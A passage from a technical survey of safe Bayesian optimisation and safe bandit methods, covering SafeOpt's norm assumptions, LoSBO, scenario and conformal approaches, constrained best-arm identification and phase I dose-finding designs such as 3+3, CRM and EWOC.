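A failed bound does harm only if it leads the learner to test an unsafe option. The second experiment therefore ran SafeOpt for 20 trials at a time, with 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions. It also included two alternatives, Real-β-SafeOpt and LoSBO. Real-β-SafeOpt is the original algorithm with a proven multiplier that a computer can evaluate. This multiplier uses only the points the learner has tested, whereas Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula uses the most that any set of tests could reveal about the function. Real-β-SafeOpt still requires an upper limit on the norm, but LoSBO, explained below, does not.

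In the table, final performance measures how far the value of the option that looked best at the end lies from the safety threshold toward the function's maximum.

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
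| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With a multiplier of 2, about one run in 25 tested something unsafe, but on the worst function more than one in four did. A user who doesn't know the function can't tell in advance whether its rate will be that high.

Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm had no violations in a million runs, but in 30% of them the search never started. The norm is part of the multiplier on the standard deviation, so a norm of 10 makes the multiplier larger than 10. If the model's noise variance is 0.01, one measurement of a seed leaves a standard deviation of about 0.1. The margin of error is then more than 1, compared with 0.2 under the rule-of-thumb multiplier of 2, so a seed has to be far above the safety threshold before the learner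 can certify its neighbours.

### Why nobody knows the norm

Engineers often know how large a quantity can get or how fast it can change, but the RKHS norm is neither of these. For many kernels, it is a kind of energy that gives heavy weight to rapid wiggles. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed several exact formulas for the norm and knew of no practically relevant case in which anyone had used one to turn realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound on it. Some formulas need only the function's values at finitely many points, but they give lower bounds and require noise-free values.

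The norm also depends on the kernel's length scale. A bump of height 1 with the shape of a squared exponential kernel has norm 1 if the model's length scale matches the bump's. If the model's length scale is 1.4 times the bump's, the norm is about 1.9. At √2 times (about 1.41) or more, the norm is infinite, so no finite bound on it is valid.

An example shows how underestimating the norm leads to an unsafe test. Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and the learner assumes a norm of at most 1. It measures a seed's value as 0.60 with negligible noise, so the multiplier on the standard deviation equals the assumed norm. Half a length scale away, the model predicts 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.47. The lower bound is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06, which is above the threshold, so the learner certifies that option as safe.

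Suppose the true function is a bump of height 4.18 centred on the seed minus a bump of height 4.06 centred on the newly certified option. This function equals 0.60 at the seed, as measured, but −0.37 at the other option, which is therefore unsafe. Its norm is 2, twice the assumed value. With the correct norm, the lower bound would have been 0.53 − 0.94 = −0.41, and the learner would not have tried the option.

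The learner cannot detect the mistake from the measurement at the seed, because many functions with norms below 1 also pass through 0.60 there. It can see that the norm must be at least 2 only after testing the unsafe option.

Assuming a very high norm as a precaution limits how far the learner can explore. From the same measurement, the learner can certify options up to 0.55 length scales away if it assumes a norm of 1, 0.29 if it assumes 2, and 0.15 if it assumes 4. If options are 0.2 length scales apart, a learner that assumes 4 cannot leave its seed. Users also have little idea what value would count as high.

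A correct norm does not protect the learner if other settings are wrong. Fiedler and colleagues gave Real-β-SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, which amounts to assuming that the function changes much more slowly than it does. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of runs on the worst function. The worst function's rate cannot be lower than the overall rate, so at least one figure is wrong, but both are far above the permitted 1%.

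### Relying on slope and noise limits

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is the solution that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It uses the Gaussian process to choose among certified options but not to certify them. After measuring a value y at x, it certifies every option x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where L is the Lipschitz constant and E is an upper limit on the size of the noise. The true value at x is at least y − E, so x′ is safe by the same Lipschitz argument that SafeOpt uses. If L and E are valid, every test is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. Users can then set the multiplier as they like, even during a run, because it affects only which safe option comes next.

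The function in the example never changes by more than 2 per length scale. With the slope limit L set to 2, LoSBO certifies options up to 0.30 length scales from the seed, where the true value is just above zero, and leaves out the unsafe one at 0.5. But if the user sets L to 1, LoSBO certifies everything up to 0.60, including the unsafe option, so a wrong slope limit is as dangerous as a wrong norm.

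The case for LoSBO is that engineers have better ways to find a limit on the function's slope (a Lipschitz constant). Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* objects that the Lipschitz constant is typically unknown too. The learner cannot estimate it from early trials because those trials must already be safe.

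The limit on noise can also be hard to justify, because normally distributed noise has no maximum. If the user sets E to three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 100 measurements overstates the true value by more than E is about 13%. Even noise with a known limit can cause false alarms, because a safe option near the threshold may give a reading below it and trigger an emergency stop. For that reason, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the noise limit in their tests.

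LoSBO had no violations in those tests and the best final performance of the methods compared. However, the experimenters calculated the slope limit L by evaluating each true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. The results therefore show how well LoSBO works when L is nearly exact. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it sometimes doesn't, although they saw no such case.

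### Sampling possible functions

A slope limit does not help when a system can jump from one behaviour to another. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* instead assumes that the unknown function is a random draw from a distribution that a computer can sample. The user defines this distribution by choosing basic shapes, such as waves or steps, and a distribution for their weights.

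In each round, the method works as follows:

1. It generates many random functions and adjusts each to fit the measurements, allowing for simulated noise.
2. At every option, it takes the lowest and highest values among these functions as the lower and upper bounds.
3. It certifies the options whose lower bounds meet the threshold, then chooses a test much as SafeOpt does.

A theory called the scenario approach determines how many random functions to sample. If the unknown function has the same distribution as the sampled ones, it is unlikely to leave a band that contains all of a large sample. In an example with 1,000 options, the basic theorem requires 21,338 functions to get a band that misses the unknown function with probability at most 10%. There is a further 0.1% chance that the sample is unrepresentative and the band is worse. A refined version counts how many functions touch the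 edges of the band. Its final sample had 674 functions, 28 of which touched the edges. The resulting band was narrower than the basic theorem's over most of the range.

This guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's in two ways. It applies to each round separately, so a 10% failure probability would permit an average of two unsafe tests in 20. It also averages over functions, so it does not protect a user whose function is unusual for the chosen distribution. The adjusted functions generally do not follow the distribution that Bayes's rule would give after the measurements, so the user has to assume that the unknown function follows the distribution the method produces.

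The researchers used the method to tune two settings of a controller for a real Furuta pendulum, which balances upright on a rotating arm. The pendulum stayed within its angle limits in all 20 trials, and it swayed much less with the final settings than with the initial ones. But 20 safe trials are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If each trial had an independent 13% chance of a violation, all 20 would still be safe about 6% of the time. The researchers leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

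### Other kinds of noise

The usual multipliers assume sub-Gaussian noise of a known scale that is the same for every option. But radar readings and network delays can have extreme errors much more often than sub-Gaussian noise does, and a machine can be noisier at some settings than at others. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* applies the scenario approach to noise instead of to functions. In each round, it draws simulated errors from the assumed noise distribution and uses the largest as a limit on the real error. It calculates a multiplier from these limits. With a 10% failure probability and one unknown function, it draws 71 simulated errors in round one and 128 in round 20.

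The method still needs the RKHS norm and a noise distribution it can sample from. The researchers set the norm to 1 in all their tests. This was correct for the artificial functions, which they had scaled to match, but only an assumption for the simulated robot arm. The method's theorem states that a whole run is safe with probability at least 90% under these settings. But the noise bounds behind the theorem allow a 10% failure probability in each round, and the proof does not add up these probabilities across rounds. It is safer to read the guarantee as applying to single rounds.

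In one illustrated run, with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting, the new method stayed safe while a standard one tested unsafe options. The comparison favours the new method because the experimenters told the standard one that the noise scale was 0.00001, whereas the typical error at a setting of 0.5 was about 0.1. The new method also tuned the simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a safety violation, with normally distributed noise.

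### Controlling the rate of violations

Conformal methods can limit how often unsafe tests occur without assuming that the Gaussian process is correct, but they don't guarantee that every test is safe. They use past prediction errors to set how cautious the search is. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) builds on a method by Zhang and colleagues that keeps the share of unsafe tests over T trials at or below a chosen rate α.

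The method raises the multiplier after each violation and lowers it gradually after safe trials. Suppose T is 100, α is 0.1 and the update rate is 0.5. The learner keeps a caution score that starts at zero, rises by about 0.46 after a violation and falls by about 0.035 after a safe trial. When the score is zero, the multiplier is also zero, so the learner certifies any option whose predicted value meets the threshold. One violation raises the multiplier to 0.62, and a second immediately afterwards raises it to 1.8. A third in a row takes the score past 1 and makes the multiplier infinite, so the learner can choose only the seeds until the score falls.

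A badly wrong model therefore slows the learner but cannot push the violation rate above α. The learner must observe after each trial whether it was safe, and in this example it becomes cautious only after committing violations. Like soft enforcement, the method does not limit how severe any one violation is, so with α = 0.01 and 1,000 patients, it permits ten violations of any size.

Avery and colleagues extend the method to cases where a new treatment must not do much worse than standard care would have done for the same patient. Nobody can observe that standard-care outcome once the patient has received something else, so the extension uses earlier data to calculate a limit that the outcome will not exceed, with a chosen probability. It then compares the new treatment's result with this limit. Because the limit will sometimes be too low, the extension also slightly lowers the permitted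 violation rate. In tests with a chemical reaction simulator and film ratings, violations stayed within the chosen rate.

### The record on real machines

The main defence of the fixed multiplier is that it has worked. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reviews 110 studies that tuned controllers on real hardware. Of these, 16 used safe exploration, on systems including quadrotors, pendulums and a legged robot. Most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimization fix the multiplier, for example at 2 or 3. Two of the critics, Menn and Trimpe, co-wrote the review, as did Schoellig, who helped develop SafeOpt-MC. They accept that a fixed multiplier often invalidates the guarantee but argue that it can still make the learner usefully cautious.

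Fiedler and colleagues also accept that the rule of thumb can be useful. Their simulations suggest that a good record is not surprising, since 96% of runs with a multiplier of 2 had no violation. If each of the 16 studies had consisted of one run with that same risk, the chance of no violations at all would have been about 52%. We therefore cannot tell from such a record whether a method's risk per run is 4% or 1%. The record is better evidence that experts can choose sensible settings for machines they know than that the same settings would protect a new machine.

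If researchers choose the multiplier by trying several values until the violations stop, the tuning itself involves unsafe tests. That may be acceptable if a violation only ends an experiment early, but not if the first one destroys the robot or injures a patient.

Most studies of safe tuning also fix the model's other settings in advance, commonly with a short length scale. A short length scale is cautious because it makes the model uncertain even a short distance from each measurement. It does not always work, and one team tuning an autonomous racing car attributed safety violations to wrong model settings. The review calls for someone to show, outside the laboratory, how to determine the multiplier and these settings before the first trial. Menn and colleagues have at least used LoSBO's approach to tune steering controllers in cars.

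The methods are also limited by the number of settings to tune. Most of the hardware studies tuned fewer than ten, while simulation studies often tune more than 100. LoSBO, like SafeOpt, needs a finite list of options, which becomes impractical beyond about three settings.

Fiedler and colleagues also propose LoS-GP-UCB, a version of LoSBO that doesn't need a list of options. Each measurement certifies a ball of options around it as safe, and the algorithm searches inside each ball for the highest upper bound. In tests with one setting, it performed only slightly worse than LoSBO. They also ran it on functions with two, six and ten settings. Removing the list makes the computation manageable, but each certificate still covers very little of the search space when there are many settings. If every setting runs from 0 to 1, a certificate with a radius of 0.3 can cover 60% of the range of a single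 setting, but at most about 0.0015% of the combinations of ten.

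## How many trials does it take to find the best safe option?

A laboratory that screens drug compounds wants to find the best safe one in as few tests as possible, even if some tests go badly. Researchers call this problem best-arm identification. The learner decides when to stop testing and must then name the best safe option with probability at least 1−δ. Its performance is measured by the number of trials it uses, not the reward it collects during them.

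In a search for the best safe option, the safety limit may apply only to the final choice or to every trial as well. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Carlsson, Basu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with computer hardware. Engineers who want the best policy for a low-energy device can search on a more powerful machine, and then only the final policy has to meet the energy limit. If they search on the device itself, every trial has to meet it too. Tests on cells in a dish and tests on patients differ in the same way.

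### Two ways to rule out an option

If only the final answer has to be safe, the learner may test any option, including unsafe ones. As before, telling apart two values that differ by g takes on the order of 1/g² trials.

Many options are both unsafe and less rewarding than the best safe one. The learner can rule out such an option by showing either fact. To identify the best safe option, the learner must show both that it is safe and that no other safe option is more rewarding.

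Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, describe a three-arm problem of this kind. Here it is with illustrative numbers and a cost limit of 0.5:

| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost | 1/(reward gap to arm 1)² | 1/(distance to limit)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | – | 25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 10,000 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 4 | 10,000 |

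Arm 1 is the best safe arm. The way to establish this that takes the fewest trials is to show that arm 1 is safe, arm 2 is unsafe and arm 3 has a low reward, which takes about 35 trials in total. A learner that first determined whether every arm was safe would need about 10,000 trials on arm 3 alone, and one that first ranked the arms by reward would need about as many on arm 2.

Now suppose arm 1 has a cost of 0.49 instead of 0.30. The total rises to about 10,010 trials, nearly all of them to confirm that arm 1 is safe. At a cost of 0.495, the total would be about 40,000.

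These totals leave out a factor that depends on the noise and on δ. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, study tests that measure either reward or cost, but not both. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, they prove that every algorithm needs an average of at least

2H·log(1/(2.4δ))

tests, where H is the total for the cheapest plan. With δ = 0.05, that is about 150 tests for the original problem and 42,000 for the one with arm 1 close to the limit.

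### Finding the cheaper plan

The learner doesn't know the distances in advance, so it has to discover which ground is easier for each arm. Katz-Samuels and Scott (2019), in *Top Feasible Arm Identification*, do this with an algorithm called TF-LUCB. Each trial of an arm measures its reward and all its safety attributes. To find a single best arm, TF-LUCB repeats these steps:

1. It drops every arm that the data show to be unsafe.
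2. It picks the remaining arm with the highest average reward, the leader.
3. It picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on reward among the others, the challenger.
4. It tries both.

The learner stops when it has certified the leader as safe and either no other arm remains or the leader's lower bound on reward is at least as high as every other remaining arm's upper bound. An arm with a low reward soon stops being the challenger, so the learner never has to determine whether that arm is safe.

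Katz-Samuels and Scott tested this on the rheumatoid arthritis data that Chen and colleagues also used, with a limit of 25% on infections. Of the patients on 25 mg, 25.9% had infections, so showing that this dose is unsafe takes on the order of 1/0.009², or about 12,300 trials. Showing that it is less effective than 75 mg takes only on the order of 60 trials, because it helped 34% of patients, compared with 46.9% for 75 mg. A method that first determined which doses were safe needed 4.52 times as many trials as TF-LUCB. In a second test, the task was to find, among 21 online workers, the three most accurate who averaged less than 15 seconds per question. Here the safety-first method needed 2.88 times as many trials as TF-LUCB, because response times varied so much that average speed was hard to measure.

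Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm also picks a leader and a challenger. It tests the reward of each arm. If it has not yet certified an arm as safe, it also tests one of that arm's safety constraints, favouring those that look likely to fail. They compared it with two simpler methods on three problems, averaging ten runs each. The table gives the number of tests each method used relative to their algorithm's.

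| Problem | Safety first | Reward first |
|---|---|---|
| All better-paying arms are unsafe | 0.58 | 3.09 |
| All arms are safe | 3.13 | 0.84 |
| A mixture of cases | 4.00 | 3.47 |

The paper describes its algorithm as only slightly worse than the best method on the first two problems, but on the first problem it needed about 1.7 times as many tests as a method that checks safety first. A user who already knows that options are easier to rule out for being unsafe than for performing worse can save tests by checking safety first.

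Having several constraints makes a safe arm harder to confirm, because it must satisfy all of them, though unsafe arms become easier to rule out because violating one constraint is enough. Cai and Kandasamy add a 50% limit on adverse events of any kind to the arthritis problem. Only the 150 mg dose then qualifies, with 46.5% adverse events and 20.9% infections. In their formula, H is about 1,730, of which about 1,410 comes from confirming that this dose meets both limits.

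### When the number of trials is fixed

A company may have money for a fixed number of trials, T, and want the smallest chance of a wrong answer. *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (Mukherjee and Moharir, 2026) studies arms with several attributes, such as a garage that customers rate separately for each service. An arm qualifies only if the mean of every attribute is above a threshold, and the best arm is the qualifying one with the highest average.

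Their algorithm, FCSR, drops one arm per round. It scores an arm by its average if every attribute looks acceptable, and otherwise by its worst attribute. It also reserves some trials for attributes that currently look too low, so that bad luck is less likely to eliminate the best arm early. For K arms and noise of scale R, the probability of error is at most

3K²·exp(−T/(32R²·H·log K))

once T is large enough. H again depends on inverse squared distances, but it counts every unacceptable arm's distance to the threshold, even if a low average would be enough to rule that arm out. An arm like arm 3 therefore makes this bound much worse.

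Mukherjee and Moharir prove a lower bound of the same form for the hardest problems, but with a very different constant in the exponent. With five arms, R = 1 and H = 1,000, the upper bound falls below 5% only after more than 370,000 trials. The result is therefore more useful for identifying hard problems than for planning the number of trials.

### Linear models

When rewards and costs are linear, Camilleri and colleagues' algorithm, BESIDE, has to choose trials both to compare rewards and to check safety, because the best trials for the first purpose may be poor for the second.

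In one of their examples, two options differ greatly in their first feature and hardly at all in their second. A learner that only compares rewards should spend nearly all its trials on the first feature. But the second option is slightly unsafe, and its safety could depend on either feature, so showing that it is unsafe requires plenty of data on both. To find an answer within ε of correct, a learner that designs its trials only to compare rewards needs on the order of 1/ε³ trials, while BESIDE needs about 1/ε². With ε = 0.01, that is a hundredfold difference, ignoring constants and logarithms.

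In simulations with up to 100 unrelated arms, BESIDE needed as few as half the trials of a method that first determined which arms were safe. Camilleri and colleagues also adapted the idea to training a classifier that predicts whether people earn over $50,000 a year, with a limit on the share of positive predictions that are wrong. The adapted method needed about half as many labelled examples as random sampling to reach a given error rate.

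*Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) studies linear problems with a fixed number of trials. Its algorithm draws random plausible weights for reward and cost, then favours trials where those weights and the current estimates predict different results.

### When the answer is a mixture

The best safe option may also be a mixture of arms, like the half-and-half policies described earlier. Carlsson and colleagues study mixtures under known constraints, using the example of a meal plan that must meet nutrition rules. They show that constraints can make the search easier or harder.

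Suppose three dishes have mean tastes of 1, 0.95 and 0.2. Finding the best one means telling the first two apart, which takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 trials. If a rule forbids the second dish, the remaining gap is 0.8 and a few trials are enough. Now suppose the tastes are 1, 0.5 and 0.4. The first dish is easy to identify, but if a rule limits it to half the plan, the learner also has to find the second-best dish. The gap the learner must detect shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, so the search takes about 25 times as many trials.

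*Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) extends this to constraints that the learner must estimate. In its three-arm example, changing one constraint by 0.005 changes the best mixture and raises the number of trials needed to something on the order of 40,000. Das and Basu therefore accept any feasible mixture whose reward is within a tolerance r of the best. Their algorithm, LAGEX, needed the fewest trials of the methods they compared.

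### Known rewards and unknown limits

Sometimes the rewards are known and only the constraint is unknown. For example, a company may know its profit on each product design but have to ask customers which designs are acceptable. Carlsson and colleagues cite 2022 work by Lindner and others on a linear version of this problem, in which a single unknown constraint represents people's preferences.

With unrelated arms, a learner that knows the rewards can start with the most rewarding arm and work down until it finds a safe one, without testing the rest. In the three-arm example it would test only arm 1, for a total of 25 instead of 35. If arm 2 had a reward of 0.81, the learner would have to rule it out first, adding about 6. Knowing the rewards does not help when the best safe arm is close to the limit. With arm 1 at a cost of 0.49, the total is still 10,000.

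### Options exactly at the limit

As with Safe-LUCB, no finite number of trials can certify an option as safe if its cost exactly equals the limit. Any set of results would be almost as likely if the cost were slightly above the limit. A method with a good chance of certifying the borderline option would therefore have nearly the same chance of certifying a slightly unsafe one, which its guarantee forbids.

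Katz-Samuels and Scott exclude such arms from their main theorem or allow a tolerance. Camilleri and colleagues let the chosen option exceed each limit by up to ε and fall short of the best safe reward by up to ε. This tolerance also caps the number of trials. If the learner can test every candidate directly, it needs at most on the order of d/ε² trials for d features, ignoring logarithmic factors, however close the options are to the limit.

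A user who cannot accept going over the limit at all can lower it by ε before starting. The answer is then safe under the original limit with probability at least 1−δ, but the guarantee compares it only with options at least ε below that limit. The loss can be large if the best option is within ε of the original limit and the next best is much worse.

Chen and colleagues note that methods that quickly identify good options can guarantee safety only up to a given precision, even when they are allowed to explore without restriction. This is normal with adjustable doses or mixtures, because the best option usually lies right at the safety limit.

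### When every trial must be safe

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) also requires safety during the search. Each arm has an adjustable level, such as the dose of a drug, and the learner knows one safe level for each arm. It must find the arm that gives the most reward at its highest safe level, but it doesn't need to find that level exactly.

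In the simpler version, reward and cost are both proportional to the level. The algorithm, SafeBAI-Linear, works in stages. In each stage it does the following for every remaining arm:

1. It tests the arm at the highest level certified so far, often enough to measure average reward and cost to within ε. It halves ε at every stage.
2. It divides the cost limit by the highest plausible cost per unit, which gives the new certified level.
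3. It divides the limit by the lowest plausible cost per unit, which gives a level that the highest safe one cannot exceed.

It then drops every arm whose highest plausible safe reward is below the reward that some other arm guarantees.

The table applies this to the earlier drug with a cost of 0.8 per unit and a limit of 0.4, starting from a dose of 0.1. Its values are for two drugs, noise of scale 0.1 and δ = 0.05, assuming the estimates equal the true values.

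| Stage | ε | Trials | Dose tested | Dose certified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 44 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 185 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 767 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Suppose this drug gives a reward of 1 per unit and a second drug, with the same cost, gives 0.4. After stage 5, the first drug guarantees a reward of at least 0.41, while the second can give at most 0.27. So the learner drops the second drug without testing it above a dose of 0.37.

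For unit noise and no upper limit on the levels, Wang and colleagues prove that the number of trials must be at least of order

[1 + (r*/c*)² + (r_i/c_i)²]/Δ_i²

summed over the other arms. Here r and c are reward and cost per unit, the star marks the best arm, and Δ_i is the difference between the two arms' highest safe rewards. The ratios reflect the extra work of finding out where each arm's limit lies. For the two drugs, they raise the sum from 11 to 31. The bound holds even for a learner that may use every safe level from the start.

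SafeBAI-Linear matches this bound up to constants and logarithms when the differences between arms are small enough. Keeping every trial safe then adds little to the number of trials. But the algorithm's upper bound also has terms that don't depend on those differences, including one that grows as 1/τ⁸, where τ is the safety limit. Ignoring its other factors, this term is about 1,500 per arm for a limit of 0.4 and 100 million per arm for a limit of 0.1.

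Real responses are rarely proportional to the dose. The second algorithm, SafeBAI-Monotonic, assumes only that reward never falls as the level rises, and that cost always rises, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. It certifies higher levels as safe using the same Lipschitz rule as SafeOpt.

Safe trials alone cannot rule out an arm in this version. The cost curve may flatten just below the limit, so a much higher level with a much higher reward might still be safe. The learner needs to find a level over the limit, because the reward there is at least as high as at any safe level. Wang and colleagues therefore allow tests that exceed the limit by up to a chosen amount. A user who can't accept any excess has to lower the limit by that amount, and the algorithm then finds the best arm for the stricter limit. Halving the permitted excess can roughly quadruple the number of trials.

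In simulations with 3 to 20 drugs, SafeBAI-Monotonic needed about half as many trials as SafeOpt, and neither method ran an unsafe test. SafeOpt has no rule for stopping once it has found the best drug, so the researchers had to add one. The simulation is a poor model of real drugs. Toxicity is 0.5 at level zero and the limit is 0.3, so only negative levels are safe, and the best drug is the one whose effect hardly changes with the level. The result is evidence that the algorithm avoids wasted trials, but not that it would save as many in a real drug study.

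### Learning the whole safe region

Sometimes the aim is an accurate model rather than a single best option. An engine maker, for example, may want to predict exhaust temperature at every safe combination of settings. In 2015, Schreiter and colleagues proposed a method for such problems called safe active learning. It uses one Gaussian process to predict the quantity of interest and another to predict safety. It then tests the combination whose outcome is most uncertain among those that are safe with high enough probability.

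In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the uncertainty depends on where the learner has measured, not on the values it found. The learner could therefore plan all its tests in advance if there were no safety constraint, but under a constraint, the measured safety values determine which settings it can test next.

Modelling the whole safe region takes more trials than finding the best option, because the learner can't skip areas with low rewards. If the safe region is ten length scales wide in each of three settings, it contains roughly 1,000 separate neighbourhoods to measure.

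The same is true of mapping the safety boundary. With a finite list of arms, this means deciding whether each arm is safe, which *Feasible Arm Identification* (Katz-Samuels and Scott, 2018) studies with a fixed number of trials. In the original three-arm example, the total for classifying every arm is about 10,030 instead of 35, because the learner must now measure arm 3's cost despite its low reward. Bottero and colleagues' ISE algorithm addresses the continuous version using only safe tests. Most research on identifying safe options does not require this, as Gangrade and Saligrama observe.

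## How do dose-finding trials explore under a toxicity limit?

The first trials of a new cancer drug in people have to test doses that no one has taken before without harming too many patients. Doctors fix the dose levels in advance, usually three to ten, and start with the lowest. They treat a few patients at a time, record who has a severe side effect within a set period, and use the results to choose the next dose. The aim is usually to find the maximum tolerated dose, often defined as the dose whose probability of causing a severe side effect is closest to a target θ, typically between 0.2 and 0.35.

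In bandit terms, the doses are arms, toxicity is the cost and efficacy is the reward. The lowest dose is the known safe action, although the evidence for its safety comes from preclinical studies. With older chemotherapy drugs, doctors assume that efficacy rises with the dose, so they can look for the highest dose with acceptable toxicity without measuring efficacy. The limit applies to expected toxicity, so a target of 0.3 means accepting severe side effects in three patients out of ten on average.

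Dose-finding trials link the arms by assuming that toxicity never falls as the dose rises, so if one dose is safe, every lower dose is too. But this doesn't help a trial certify the higher doses it has yet to try. Even for a dose already in use, a trial needs nine patients in a row without severe toxicity to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.3. Dose-finding trials often have only about 20 to 40 patients, according to *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2022). Unlike the hard algorithms, they therefore cannot certify each new dose before trying it. Instead, they either follow a simple rule for raising the dose or assume a particular toxicity curve.

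### The 3+3 rule

The best-known rule gives the lowest dose to three patients and then works as follows:

1. If none of the three has severe toxicity, the next three patients get the next dose up.
2. If one of them does, three more patients get the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of these three has severe toxicity.
3. Otherwise the trial stops and recommends the dose below, or no dose if it has stopped at the lowest.

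A dose with toxicity p therefore passes with probability

(1−p)³ + 3p(1−p)²·(1−p)³

The probability that the rule escalates past a dose is 0.91 if the dose's toxicity is 0.1, 0.71 if it is 0.2, 0.49 if it is 0.3 and 0.17 if it is 0.5. The rule therefore escalates past about one in six doses that harm half of patients, and it also stops at nearly three in ten doses that harm only a fifth.

The errors add up over several doses. Suppose six doses have toxicities of 0.05, 0.12, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50, and the target is 0.30. The rule recommends the right dose, the fourth, in only 26% of trials. In 66% it recommends a lower dose or none, and in 8% a higher one. More patients would not help, because the rule uses only the last three or six results.

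### One update of the continual reassessment method

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990), in *Continual reassessment method*, proposed giving the next patient the dose whose toxicity, estimated from all the results so far, is closest to the target. They argued that the full shape of the toxicity curve is of little interest, so the model only has to be reasonably accurate near the target.

In a simple version, doctors first guess the toxicity g_k of each dose k. The model assumes that the true toxicity is

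p_k = g_k^a

where a is unknown. If a is above 1, the drug is safer than the doctors guessed. Because there is only one unknown number, a result at any dose changes the estimates for all of them.

Brock's *Continual Reassessment Method*, a guide to dose-finding software, gives an example with a target of 0.25. The logarithm of *a* has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1.34. Of the first five patients, two received dose 3, one received dose 4 and two received dose 5. Only one patient, on dose 5, had severe toxicity. These results raise the estimate of *a* from 1 to 1.66. The last two columns extend the example to a sixth patient, who receives dose 4.

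| Dose | Initial guess | After five patients | If the sixth has toxicity | If the sixth has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

After five patients, dose 4 is closest to the target. If the sixth patient has severe toxicity, the seventh gets dose 3. Otherwise the seventh gets dose 4 again, since 0.18 is slightly closer to 0.25 than 0.33 is.

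The method is greedy and does not account for uncertainty. It selects dose 4 for the sixth patient even though the model gives a 42% probability that this dose's toxicity is above the target. Trials often add a rule against skipping doses. In an example from *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials*, two patients on the lowest dose had no severe toxicity, and the model would have selected dose 3 next, but the rule allowed only dose 2.

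### One update of escalation with overdose control

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, propose escalation with overdose control, which picks the dose that has a probability α of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose, given the data so far. A common choice is α = 0.25. The original model has two unknowns, the maximum tolerated dose and the toxicity at the lowest dose, and lets the dose vary continuously.

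We can apply the same principle to Brock's five patients and the simpler model by choosing the highest dose whose toxicity has at most a 25% probability of exceeding the target. That probability is 2% for dose 1, 5% for dose 2, 18% for dose 3 and 42% for dose 4, so the sixth patient gets dose 3 instead of dose 4. If that patient has severe toxicity, the probabilities for doses 2 and 3 rise to 20% and 49%, and the seventh patient gets dose 2. If not, the probability for dose 4 falls only to 36%, so the seventh patient also gets dose 3.

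This is a much milder form of the pessimism that safe bandit algorithms use. With a limit of 5% instead of 25%, the same data would allow only dose 1, because the figure for dose 2 is just over 5%. The guarantee is also weaker. *GUIP1*, a paper on dose-escalation software, explains that the method keeps the expected proportion of overdosed patients at or below α. That allows an average of seven or eight overdosed patients out of 30, and the guarantee depends on the model and its starting assumptions being right.

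Some trials raise α as they go, to avoid keeping doses too low for too long. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* (Wheeler, 2016) shows that raising α can lead the method to recommend a higher dose straight after a patient has had severe toxicity. This cannot happen when α is fixed.

### Thompson sampling for doses

Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, treat the search as a bandit problem in which the best arm is the dose whose toxicity is closest to the target. Upper confidence bounds are of little use here because higher toxicity is not better, so the paper uses Thompson sampling, which picks each dose with the probability that it is the best one, given the data.

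The simplest version treats the doses as unrelated, and the expected number of patients it puts on any wrong dose provably grows only as log n, where n is the number of patients. In very large trials, no design that works well on every problem can do better. But the bound is uninformative for trials of realistic size. If the right dose has a toxicity of 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.45, the bound's main term for a trial of 36 patients is 72 patients on the wrong dose.

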